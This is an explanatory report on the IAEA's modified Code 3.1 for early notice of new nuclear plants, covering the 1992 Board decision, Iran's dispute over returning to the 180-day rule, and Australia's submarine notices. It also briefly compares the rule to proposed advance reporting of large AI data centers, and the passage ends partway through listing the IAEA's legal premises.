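# Early Notice of New Nuclear Plants: Modified Code 3.1, Iran's Dispute with the IAEA, and Planned AI Data Centers

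## How the IAEA learns about new nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, founded in 1957. Its inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and the great majority of states have accepted them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Inspectors can only check a plant they know about, so a state also has to tell the IAEA when it is going to build a new one. Iran and the IAEA have disagreed since 2007 about how early Iran has to do so.

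Code 3.1 sets the deadline for telling the IAEA about a new nuclear plant. Under its original version, the 180-day rule, a state normally had to submit a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there. Under modified Code 3.1, which followed a 1992 decision by the IAEA's governing board, the first notice is due as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorizes its construction. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was returning to the original. The IAEA maintains that Iran could not make that change on its own.

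### What a safeguards agreement covers

Each state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements differ little because the IAEA negotiates them all from one model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. Iran's agreement, reproduced in full in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), has been in force since 15 May 1974. In Article 1, Iran accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or anywhere under its control. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material means, for practical purposes, plutonium and enriched uranium. The safeguards do not cover mines or ore processing.

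A state cannot narrow this scope by declaring less. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board affirmed that inspectors have the right and the obligation to verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). The guidance also says that the IAEA has limited tools for finding undeclared material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

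Under Article 28, the aim of safeguards is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. With roughly that much material, the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. How quickly the IAEA must detect a diversion depends on how fast a state could turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

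### Why inspectors need the design

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. The IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas, and for each area the operator keeps accounts and periodically measures what is physically there. Leaving out some corrections, the sum is:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480. Its records then show 1,020 kilograms. If the year-end measurement is 1,017, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Some gap is normal in a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because every measurement has an error. To judge whether the gap is measurement error or theft, an inspector needs to know where the material flows, how well the operator measures it at each point, and whether it could leave by a route with no measuring point. An inspector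 who has never seen the plant's layout cannot rule out such a route.

This is why the state must supply design information. Under Article 43 of Iran's agreement, this includes the plant's purpose, capacity and location, its general layout and the flow of material through it, the features relevant to accounting and surveillance, and the operator's procedures for keeping track of material. The state enters this information on an IAEA form called the design information questionnaire. The IAEA uses the answers to draw the boundaries of the balance areas, choose measurement points, and decide where to put its cameras and seals.

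Under Article 76, inspectors on a routine inspection have access only to the records and to the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA agreed on beforehand. If the IAEA misunderstands a plant's design when these points are chosen, every later routine inspection can therefore miss the same part of the plant.

Article 48 allows the IAEA to send inspectors to check the plant against the questionnaire, a procedure known as design information verification. In its guidance for states, the IAEA says this right lasts from before construction until the operator has finished dismantling the plant. Inspectors visit control rooms, storage rooms and other places they rarely see on routine inspections, including some that radiation makes inaccessible while the plant is running.

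Some details of a plant are easy to see only during construction. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, note that a plant within 30 to 180 days of receiving nuclear material is often too far along for inspectors to verify those details. A worse problem, they add, is that under the 180-day rule a state that never meant to declare a plant could finish building it without telling anyone and still comply with its agreement.

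Iran's case mainly concerns two kinds of plant. An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235. These centrifuges can make both fuel for power reactors and material for bombs, according to *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. A heavy-water reactor of the type Iran was building at Arak would have produced used fuel containing plutonium well suited to weapons, though the plutonium would still have to be separated from the fuel. Because the civilian and military uses of either plant start from much the same equipment, the IAEA wants its measuring points and cameras in place before the first nuclear material arrives.

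States that share plant designs with the IAEA get some protection in return. Under Article 8, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs, and Iran can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive designs on Iranian premises instead of taking them to Vienna. Article 5 requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Early contact also lets builders include what inspectors will need in the design, which the IAEA thinks may save money over the life of the plant.

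### Where the deadline sits

The rules come in three layers, and the dispute with Iran is hard to follow without keeping them apart.

The safeguards agreement is the top-level document. Its Article 42 requires design information for a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". The article doesn't specify a number of days, so a government and an inspector could read the phrase very differently. The drafters left the time limits to the next level of documents.

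That layer is the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed document on how the state and the IAEA will apply the agreement, which Article 39 requires them to make. Its General Part covers the whole country and has numbered codes for such things as contact addresses, report forms and deadlines. Code 3.1 is one of these. In the blank version that the IAEA offers to states, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), many pages are still dated March 1974, while those with Code 3.1 are dated July 1992.

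The bottom layer consists of the facility attachments, one for each plant, which contain that plant's specific safeguards procedures. The state and the IAEA negotiate each attachment on the basis of the design information questionnaire, so a late questionnaire delays the attachment and everything else that depends on it.

The layers also differ in how the parties change them. An amendment to the agreement needs the consent of both Iran and the IAEA, and under Article 24 it enters into force under the same conditions as the original treaty did. The government and the IAEA can change the Subsidiary Arrangements through an exchange of notes, without the Board's approval. Article 39 provides that the two sides may extend or change them "by agreement". The deadline for reporting a new plant is in the Subsidiary Arrangements, so it is fairly easy to update when both sides want to. The main legal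 question in the dispute is whether one side can change it alone.

### Who does what

The state does most of the daily work. It runs a national accounting system for nuclear material, reports changes in its stocks, fills in the questionnaires and lets inspectors in.

The IAEA's Secretariat, the staff under the Director General, negotiates the Subsidiary Arrangements, carries out inspections and reports what it finds. It cannot punish anyone. Decisions that serious belong to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Under Article 18, the Board can call on a state to take a step without delay if it considers that step "essential and urgent" for verification. Under Article 19, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.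 The Board does not need proof that any material has gone missing, only a finding that the inspectors cannot rule it out.

The Board can also find a state in non-compliance, which the IAEA defines as a violation of the state's obligations under its safeguards agreement. If Iran and the IAEA disagree about what the agreement means, Article 22 lets either of them take the question to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. The Board's findings under Article 19 cannot be taken to the tribunal.

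Unlike the IAEA, the Security Council can impose sanctions and create new legal obligations. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 over earlier undeclared activities, and referred the case to the Council in February 2006. The Council then adopted six resolutions on Iran's program up to 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The Additional Protocol is a separate instrument

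Modified Code 3.1 is separate from the Additional Protocol, though news reports often mention them together. The Additional Protocol is a further legal agreement that a state can conclude in addition to its safeguards agreement. The Board approved the model for it in May 1997, five years after the change to Code 3.1. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA could make the 1992 change quickly because it already had the legal authority. The protocol involved new commitments, and governments negotiated its text from July 1996 to April 1997.

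The protocol is also much broader. A state that has one in force reports on uranium mines, on the manufacture and export of certain nuclear equipment, and on fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see many more places, in some cases with less than two hours' notice. The state must also declare its general plans for the next ten years of nuclear development and update them once a year. This overlaps a little with early notice of new plants, but Code 3.1 concerns the design of one particular plant.

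Modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol are separate, and a state can be bound by one without the other. They are confused partly because the General Part of a state's Subsidiary Arrangements, which contains Code 3.1, also holds any arrangements for the protocol, as Codes 11 to 18. Iran's history adds to the confusion because it adopted and dropped both at similar times. It accepted modified Code 3.1 in February 2003 and signed an Additional Protocol that December, which it applied but never ratified. It stopped applying the protocol in 2006 and modified Code 3.1 in 2007, then resumed applying both under the 2015 nuclear deal. Whether Iran ratified the protocol does not affect which version of Code 3.1 binds it.

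### Timeline

- **1974:** Iran's safeguards agreement enters into force on 15 May.
- **1976:** Iran's Subsidiary Arrangements take effect, with the 180-day rule.
- **1992:** The Board asks states to report new plants as soon as they decide to build them.
- **2003:** Iran accepts modified Code 3.1 in February.
- **2007:** Iran tells the IAEA in March that it is returning to the 180-day rule.
- **2009:** Iran discloses in September that it is building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom.
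- **2010:** The Security Council, in Resolution 1929, requires Iran to comply with modified Code 3.1.
- **2015:** Iran agrees with six world powers to limit its nuclear program and to apply modified Code 3.1 again.
- **2021:** Iran stops applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol in February.
- **2025:** The Board again finds Iran in non-compliance in June.
- **2026:** The disagreement over which deadline binds Iran is still open.

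The IAEA's experience is useful to people who want governments to keep track of the largest AI data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. Like an enrichment plant, such a data center is expensive and is planned well before it starts to operate, so a duty to report it in advance could give outsiders some warning. Whoever drafts that duty has to choose the event that triggers it, which could be the decision to build, the start of construction, or some date before the machines are switched on. The IAEA has worked with both an early trigger and a late one, and it has dealt with Iran's attempt to return to the late one after accepting the early one. The comparison is loose in one respect. Data centers have no counterpart to the comprehensive safeguards agreement, so a notice rule for them could not be based on an equivalent of Article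 42.

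## The 1992 decision and what it requires at each stage

### What the 180-day rule allowed

The 180-day rule required states to submit the completed questionnaire "normally not later than 180 days" before the first nuclear material arrived. States used the leeway that "normally" gave them, and the Secretariat told the Board that in practice questionnaires arrived between 180 and 30 days before the material. This remark appears in the paper that the Board approved in 1992, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint.

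With the shortest notice in that range, the IAEA had a month to work out how material would flow through the plant, agree on measuring points with the state, and get equipment and inspectors there. The Secretariat told the Board in November 1991 that this was too little time. It wanted much earlier notice, "both to enhance knowledge and to reinforce confidence".

The deadline could also move, because it was counted back from the arrival of nuclear material, and the state decided when that would be. As Rosenthal and colleagues note, the rule therefore never fixed a reporting date. If construction fell a year behind, the deadline slipped by a year. An inspector who found a half-built enrichment plant could not say that the state was late, since the government could always answer that the uranium was more than 180 days away.

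Inspectors found plants in this position in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers there than any safeguards agreement provides, and its inspectors uncovered a secret program to build nuclear weapons. At some sites Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement regardless of the deadline for design information, because it was already processing undeclared uranium at a conversion plant at Al Jesira and an enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya.

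Three other large plants were at an advanced stage of construction but had not yet received nuclear material. Ash Sharqat was a second plant, like Al Tarmiya, for enriching uranium with electromagnets. Al Furat was a production-scale centrifuge plant, and Al Atheer was a site for developing and making nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq was "under no firm obligation" to tell the IAEA about any of the three until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material.

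An earlier deadline would probably not have made Iraq report these plants, since it was hiding a weapons program. The earlier deadline matters when someone else discovers an undeclared plant. Under the 180-day rule, Iraq could have said it planned to declare Al Furat on time, and nobody could have shown otherwise. If Iraq had owed notice as soon as it decided to build, the undeclared building would itself have been a violation.

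Someone still has to find an undeclared plant, though. At least one government suspected Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip at the time without much stronger evidence. An earlier deadline for design information also doesn't cover the workshops where Iraq made and tested centrifuge parts, because no nuclear material enters them. Governments addressed such workshops later, in the Additional Protocol.

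### The proposal and the objections

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told US senators in 1991 that the lessons of Iraq showed how to give inspections "sharper teeth". That November the Secretariat proposed its first reforms to the Board in a paper numbered GOV/2554. Half of the paper dealt with special inspections, in which inspectors go beyond the places and information that routine inspections cover, and the other half dealt with design information. The Secretariat proposed that states submit preliminary information as soon as they decided to construct a plant, authorize its construction or modify it, and submit more during construction and testing.

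The Secretariat wanted to make it harder for a state to bring a plant to the point of operation without the IAEA's knowledge, to remove any doubt about whether the state meant to place the plant under safeguards, and to gain time to plan inspections. For planning alone, a deadline two or three years before operation might have been enough. Removing doubt about a state's intentions requires earlier notice, because the IAEA can't infer anything from a state's silence about a construction site if the state may lawfully withhold that information.

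The Board discussed the paper in December 1991, and the Secretariat revised it in January 1992. When the Board took it up again in February, most members accepted the idea in principle and argued about how it would work.

Germany said it would be difficult to determine which information was relevant at the earliest stage of a project, and Canada, Egypt and Cuba agreed. India and Zaire objected that such early information was too trivial and too expensive to collect. Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines also worried about the cost. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign companies sometimes help design a plant, and a government would then need their consent before passing their work to the IAEA.

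The complaint about trivial and expensive data is the weakest of these objections. At the start the Secretariat mainly wanted the plant's purpose, size and location, and a government can hardly approve a plant without knowing those. The German objection is more serious, because early drawings change, and sending every version to the Secretariat creates work for both sides. The Secretariat could reply that several states already routinely sent in their designs in stages. Bulgaria's problem was also real, but a government can solve it by writing the duty to report into its contract with the foreign designer.

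A government's position in this debate depended a good deal on whether the rule would apply to it. Britain, France, Russia and the United States fully supported the proposal, and China said nothing. All five have nuclear weapons, so the NPT does not oblige them to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. India, Pakistan and Cuba, which were outside the NPT at the time, had agreements that covered only particular plants and wanted to keep it that way. India and Pakistan argued that the existing rules were good enough and that the IAEA should apply them better in the states with comprehensive agreements. Belgium, which would have to comply, hoped that the new measures would apply to everyone.

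Brazil, speaking for Argentina as well, suggested a compromise in which states would provide the information in stages, with a preliminary questionnaire before construction. Rosenthal and colleagues say this suggestion led to the January revision, but the revision probably came first. They cite a meeting record for the suggestion, and the IAEA Director General's report *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) places that record in the February session. If that is right, Brazil and Argentina were commenting on a text that already included stages, and their proposal did more to build agreement around the Secretariat's approach than to change it.

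The cost argument came up again at the same session, over a separate proposal on trade in nuclear goods. Blix asked in reply what price member states were prepared to pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

### What the Board decided

The Board approved the text in February 1992, with small changes that Germany had proposed. Its operative part has two sentences with mild verbs. The Board agreed first to "call upon all parties to comprehensive safeguards agreements to provide the information", and then to request the Secretariat and the same states "to adapt, where appropriate, the related Subsidiary Arrangements".

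Neither sentence put a new deadline into any state's Subsidiary Arrangements. In a September 1992 report, the IAEA's Director General told member states that adoption of the Board's recommendations "requires the amendment of the Subsidiary Arrangements" and that the Secretariat had begun to consult governments about this. Each amendment takes effect on the date given in the notes exchanged by the IAEA and the state.

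Modified Code 3.1 came into force state by state, as each accepted the new deadline through its own exchange with the IAEA. According to the IAEA, Iran confirmed its acceptance in a letter dated 26 February 2003, eleven years after the Board's decision.

The Board asked states to report early "pending such action", meaning until they had amended their Subsidiary Arrangements. A state that kept to the 180-day rule in 1993 was therefore ignoring the Board's request but still meeting the deadline in its own arrangements.

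One of the German changes reversed the order of the two sentences. The Secretariat had put the amendment of the arrangements first, and Germany had the call for information moved ahead of it because the safeguards agreement ranks above the arrangements. This makes little practical difference, but it fits the Secretariat's view that the agreements already gave it a basis for asking for early information. In a 1996 legal review, the Secretariat listed early design information among the measures it could carry out under its existing authority, citing the model agreement's articles on design information. It listed states' general plans for future nuclear development among the measures that needed a new legal agreement.

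The proposal on trade in nuclear goods, which came before the Board at the same February session, met much more resistance. States would have reported exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and inspectors would have checked the reports. Japan objected that the part on equipment went beyond the model agreement and would need significant changes in national law. Other members doubted that the checks were worth their cost. In 1993 the Board settled for a reporting scheme that the IAEA describes as voluntary in its guidance for states. By contrast, states already had to give the IAEA design information, so the Board only had to ask for it sooner.

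### What the state owes at each stage

In the IAEA's template for Subsidiary Arrangements, the new Code 3.1 begins with plants that already exist when a state's safeguards agreement enters into force, including any still under construction. The state has 60 days to report them. The next lines cover a new plant from the decision to build it until after it starts operating.

Code 3.1.2 requires the state to provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to construct the plant or to authorize its construction, "whichever is earlier". The text the Board approved omits the last three words. They matter when a company builds the plant and the government licenses it, because the two decisions may be months apart. Neither text defines a decision to construct, though the Board's version adds that it comes "well before construction actually begins".

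At this point the state only has to identify the plant and give its general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location. It should also send any information it already has on the form and flow of the nuclear material or the layout of the main equipment. For a centrifuge plant, a short letter with the site, the annual capacity and a rough plan of the halls would cover most of this.

The IAEA uses this first notice mainly to plan. It has to budget for inspectors and equipment, and it may have to develop new ways to measure the nuclear material in an unfamiliar type of plant. The Board's text gives both needs as reasons for early notice, along with the political aim of creating confidence that the plant has a peaceful purpose.

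Under Code 3.1.3, the state sends further information as the design develops, early in each of the project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning phases. The IAEA can still influence the plant during this period, and the Secretariat regarded preliminary design as the easiest phase for making alterations. An engineer can then reroute a pipe on paper so that all the material passes one measuring point, or leave a wall free for a camera. Making the same change a few years later could require breaking concrete.

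The IAEA can only suggest such changes. The changes must be consistent with running the plant safely and economically, and must not hamper or delay construction. Code 3.1.3 is the loosest of the new duties because it sets no deadline in days. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a state sent its drawings early in a phase or kept them for a year.

Under Code 3.1.4, the state must submit a completed questionnaire, based on the preliminary construction plans, at least 180 days before construction starts. The IAEA and the state can then arrange for the operator to install safeguards equipment during construction, while the walls are still open, and plan visits for inspectors to compare the building site with the questionnaire.

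Code 3.1.5 keeps the old deadline. At least 180 days before the plant first receives nuclear material, the state submits another completed questionnaire, this time describing the plant as built. Under the modified code, the IAEA should have known about the plant for years by then, whereas under the 180-day rule this questionnaire could be its first notice. The IAEA uses the new questionnaire to find out where the finished plant differs from the plans.

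Codes 3.1.6 and 3.1.7 cover only changes in the information on existing or finished plants. The state reports a significant change as soon as it has decided to make it, and again, with as-built data, as soon as possible after the work is complete. The IAEA needs both reports because an operator can alter what a plant can do without putting up a new building, for instance by connecting centrifuges in a different pattern so that they enrich uranium further. If the state changes its plans during construction, it reports that under Code 3.1.3.

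The state can report smaller changes in its first routine report on the plant's stocks after the work is done. It can also still give late notice of places such as hospitals and universities that use only small amounts of nuclear material. Under Code 3.1.10, it must report them 180 days before the material arrives.

If a state cannot provide the information in full on time, a note to the code lets it agree with the IAEA on a later date for completing it. The state cannot extend the deadline on its own. The note applies to the questionnaires and to the reports on significant changes. It does not mention Code 3.1.2 or Code 3.1.3, so a state that has not finished its design cannot use the note to delay the first notice. It has little need to, since only preliminary information is due at that stage.

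Together, the stages and the note address most of the points governments raised in the Board. A state sends little information at the start, when few details are certain, and it can ask for more time if a foreign designer is slow to release drawings. The requirement still applies to plants bought abroad, which the Board's text expressly includes.

None of these stages gives the IAEA a veto. A state that submits its questionnaire 180 days before construction may start building on the planned day, even if the IAEA objects.

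### The two rules on one timeline

Suppose a government decides on 1 January 2030 to build an enrichment plant. Construction begins on 1 January 2032, and the first uranium arrives on 1 January 2037. The two versions of Code 3.1 then produce these dates:

| Date | Event | Due under the 180-day rule | Due under modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | Decision to build | Nothing | Preliminary design information (3.1.2) |
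| 2030 onward | Design work | Nothing | Further information as the design develops (3.1.3) |
| 5 July 2031 | 180 days before construction | Nothing | Questionnaire based on construction plans (3.1.4) |
| 1 January 2032 | Construction begins | Nothing | Further information early in this phase (3.1.3) |
| 5 July 2036 | 180 days before uranium arrives | Completed questionnaire, the first notice | Questionnaire based on the plant as built (3.1.5) |
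| 1 January 2037 | Uranium arrives | Nothing further | Nothing further |

Under the modified code, the IAEA has seven years' warning, or 2,557 days, before the uranium arrives. Under the old rule it has 180 days, so the first notice comes about six and a half years later, on 5 July 2036. By then, 90 percent of the time between the start of construction and the arrival of the uranium has passed. If the state reports only 30 days ahead, as some did before 1992, the notice comes on 2 December 2036, when more than 98 percent of that time has passed. In either case, inspectors are too late to see the pipes before they are covered in concrete.

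Suppose that in March 2034 a satellite photographs the half-finished building, and the government has told the IAEA nothing. Under the 180-day rule, the state is not late and won't be for more than two years. Under the modified code, it is four years late with its first notice and has also failed to submit the questionnaire due in July 2031. The IAEA can establish that the questionnaire is overdue from the photograph alone, which shows that construction has started. To work out how late the first notice is, the IAEA has to know when the government made its decision.

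A delay also affects the two rules differently. If the uranium arrives a year late, on 1 January 2038, the only deadline under the 180-day rule moves to 5 July 2037. Under the modified code, the as-built questionnaire is also due a year later, but the dates in 2030 and 2031 don't change, and the IAEA already has the plans.

Early notice wastes some of the IAEA's effort when a project fails. If the government cancels the plant in 2033, the IAEA will have spent three years preparing for a plant that will never operate. Under the 180-day rule, it would never have heard of the plant and would have spent nothing on it. Governments complained about this kind of expense in 1992, although a cancelled plant is a much smaller problem for the IAEA than one it doesn't know about.

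The code also works poorly for a very fast project. If the government decides on 1 January 2030 and wants to start building on 1 March, the questionnaire under Code 3.1.4 would have been due on 2 September 2029, four months before the decision. The government could submit a full questionnaire on the day it decides and wait until 30 June to start building, or it could ask the IAEA to accept the missing details later. The Board's text doesn't address this case, probably because nuclear plants take years to plan.

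### Which states apply it

By 2012 the modified code had become the normal rule. In a report that May, quoted in South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*, the IAEA described Iran as "the only State with significant nuclear activities" under a comprehensive safeguards agreement that was not implementing the modified code. The statement covers the countries most likely to build an enrichment plant or a power reactor under such an agreement. It leaves out states with little or no nuclear industry, where an old version of Code 3.1 could remain in place for decades without causing problems, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, which do not have comprehensive agreements.

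Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines shows how the code is applied. On 15 September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced that, under a partnership called AUKUS, they would spend 18 months looking for the best way to supply the submarines. The NPT does not forbid a country without nuclear weapons to use nuclear material for propulsion, and Australia's safeguards agreement has a special procedure for taking such material out of normal safeguards. The IAEA nevertheless treated the buildings on land as new facilities under Code 3.1. The IAEA (2022) told the Board that on 24 November 2021 it had reminded Australia to send early design information as soon as Australia decided to build one.

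Australia replied on 31 January 2022 that it had not yet decided "to either construct or authorise construction of any nuclear facility" for the submarines. The IAEA seems to have accepted this, and to have concluded that a public search for the best way to get submarines did not trigger the duty to give notice under modified Code 3.1. In September 2022 it told the Board that Australia had complied with its reporting obligations, including those under the modified code.

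Australia gave its first notice on 10 March 2023, when it submitted preliminary design information for the planned facilities, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023). The three governments publicly announced their plan three days later. In May, inspectors carried out a design information verification at the site where Australia intends to build submarines. Australia expects the first submarine built there in the early 2040s, well over a decade after that visit. Under the 180-day rule, Australia could have submitted the design information as late as half a year before the first nuclear material arrived.

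More information followed as the plans developed, much as Code 3.1.3 requires. In October 2024 Australia announced that it would maintain the submarines at the Henderson shipyard in Western Australia. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Australia informed the agency before the announcement and submitted updated preliminary design information. By then Australia and the IAEA were discussing how to divide the planned facilities into material balance areas. They also had to agree on how to verify the nuclear material without exposing military secrets, and they were still consulting on this in June 2025, according to *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion* (2025), a joint statement to the Board published by the UK government. That was more than two years after the first notice, so six months' notice would have been far too short for these consultations.

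Australia is an easy case, however, because it wanted to reassure other governments about an unusual project and so had good reason to report on time. Its notice reached the IAEA long before construction, but only three days before the plan became public.

South Korea may be a harder case. In late October 2025 the United States agreed that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines. Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, argues that modified Code 3.1 legally obliges South Korea to report its plans, and finds no sign that it had done so by early 2026. Australia's experience partly weakens this argument, because the IAEA did not fault Australia for sending no design information during its 18 months of study, and American permission is not a South Korean decision to construct a facility. Rauf also relies on South Korea's Additional Protocol, and Australia's experience gives more support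 to that argument. Australia reported on the AUKUS partnership under its own protocol in May 2022, ten months before it sent any design information.

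## Whether Iran could return to the 180-day rule on its own

### The letters of 2003 and 2007

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 when it badly needed goodwill. In August 2002 the press had reported a large underground plant at Natanz. When the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Iran on 21 and 22 February 2003, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time. It planned to start the smaller one in June. During the visit, Iranian officials also told ElBaradei that they would accept the early deadline, and Iran confirmed this in a letter dated 26 February.

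ElBaradei treated the matter as settled. In his June 2003 report to the IAEA Board, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, he wrote that the old arrangements had been in force "from 1976 to 26 February 2003" and that Iran now had to give notice as soon as it decided to build. He mentioned no condition, such as a vote in parliament.

Iran also began to apply the new deadline. On 5 May 2003 it told the IAEA that it intended to start building a heavy-water reactor at Arak in 2004. Under the 180-day rule it could have waited years to report the reactor. But according to *Iran witholding info from IAEA for fear of US, Israel actions*, an Associated Press report in The Jerusalem Post, Iran was slow to tell the IAEA about tunnels it was building at Isfahan for part of its enrichment program.

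Relations worsened after the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. That December the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and on 27 December the Majlis, Iran's parliament, passed a law requiring the government to review its cooperation with the IAEA. On 24 March 2007 the Council adopted Resolution 1747. The resolution blocked Iranian arms exports and froze the assets of 28 people and organizations, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*.

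The cabinet responded the next evening by deciding to halt part of Iran's cooperation. The government spokesman, Gholamhossein Elham, cited the December law and said the halt would last "until Iran's case returns to IAEA from the Security Council". Iran Watch's *Elham* (2007) preserves the news report. Elham added that the NPT itself requires only six months' notice before a plant starts up, but the NPT contains no such deadline. Both the six-month rule and the modified rule come from the Subsidiary Arrangements, so Iran was not dropping an optional addition and falling back on the treaty.

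In a letter dated 29 March, Iran told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the modified code and was going back to the 1976 version. It said it had "accepted" the modified code in 2003, but parliament had still not ratified it. ElBaradei quoted from the letter two months later in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007). Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, signed the letter. In passages that the Associated Press saw, he also blamed American and Israeli threats of attack and accused the IAEA of leaking confidential information.

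The IAEA replied on 30 March. It called the decision regrettable and contrary to what the Board had decided, and it asked Iran to reconsider.

The dispute spread to inspections two weeks later, on 13 April, when Iran told the IAEA that a visit to check the design of the Arak reactor was not justified because, under the 1976 version, the reactor was still far from receiving nuclear material. This argument fails even if Iran could return to the 180-day rule, because Code 3.1 only sets when design information must be handed over. The IAEA's right to verify that information comes from Article 48, and Iran had already handed over information on the Arak reactor.

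ElBaradei stated the IAEA's position on the code in his May report. He wrote that under Article 39, agreed Subsidiary Arrangements "cannot be modified unilaterally", and that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending them. According to a leaked American cable on WikiLeaks (2007), Germany, speaking for the European Union and about a dozen associated countries, also told the Board that Iran could not change Code 3.1 alone. The IAEA's chief lawyer repeated the position in March 2009 in the *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009).

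### Iran's case

Iran's main legal argument is that parliament never ratified the modified code. Sahimi (2009) makes this case in *Has Iran Violated Its Nuclear Safeguards Obligations?*, an essay on the PBS website. Sahimi writes that the constitution adopted after the 1979 revolution required parliament to ratify international agreements because the Shah had signed harmful ones without asking it. When American pressure over the nuclear program grew, members of parliament demanded a vote on the nuclear agreements that the previous president, Mohammad Khatami, had made with the IAEA and with Britain, France and Germany. In Sahimi's account, Iran had applied the modified code voluntarily while it waited for that vote.

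Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules on how states make and end treaties, lets a state apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. If Iran's 2003 letter made acceptance depend on a vote in parliament, a letter much like the one of 29 March would have been enough to end that acceptance.

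Iran later put more emphasis on having acted voluntarily. In *Communication Dated 5 March 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission of the* (2014), Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA wrote that Iran had "voluntarily implemented" the modified code from 2003 and had suspended it because of Security Council resolutions that it called illegal. In the passages ElBaradei quoted from the 2007 letter, Iran had said that it "accepted" the code.

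The complaint about the Council is older than the letter. In February 2007 Soltanieh wrote to ElBaradei that the IAEA was the "sole and pivotal authority", according to Iran Watch's *Iran Expresses Willingness to Resolve Remaining Problems on Nuclear Case*. Sahimi argues that the Board broke the IAEA's statute when it referred the case to the Council, and that Iran withdrew from the modified code in retaliation. The Board made the referral in February 2006, and Iran kept applying the modified code for another 13 months. Sahimi dates the referral to February 2007, which makes the retaliation look immediate. Resolution 1747 explains the timing much better, and the Iranian government named it as the reason at the time, according to Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007).

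Iran also had a serious security reason. Soltanieh wrote that while threats of military action lasted, Iran had to protect information that could help an attacker. A first notice under the modified code gives a plant's location, which is what an air force planning a raid would most want to know. Article 5 of the safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to keep such information confidential, but it also lets the Secretariat give the Board specific information when necessary for safeguards, and the United States sits on the Board. In a later letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran said it had already complained in September 2005 about the handling of confidential information and had asked the IAEA to consider the threat of armed attack.

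The journalist Gareth Porter argues in an article on Common Dreams (2009) that these threats were the real cause. In early 2007 the United States was building up its aircraft carriers in the Persian Gulf, and on 27 March, two days before Iran's letter, it began a large naval exercise there. On 3 April Hamidreza Taraghi, a politician from the governing coalition, said that Iran "should not volunteer information regarding our nuclear sites" because the Americans might misuse it.

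Porter is probably right that fear of an attack played a part, but the exercise cannot have prompted the decision, because the cabinet made it on 25 March, before the exercise began. That was one day after Resolution 1747, which Porter's account leaves out. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told the Associated Press that Iran might want to build a backup enrichment plant that nobody could find. Such a plant would survive an air raid, but its secrecy would also make it a good place to produce material for a bomb.

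### The argument against Iran

The IAEA's position needs four premises, one of which ElBaradei left unstated in 2007:

1. The Subsidiary Arrangements bind both Iran and the IAEA.
2. The change of February 2003 took full effect, without waiting for parliament.
3. Neither side can change the arrangements without the other's consent.
4. Neither side can suspend them alone.

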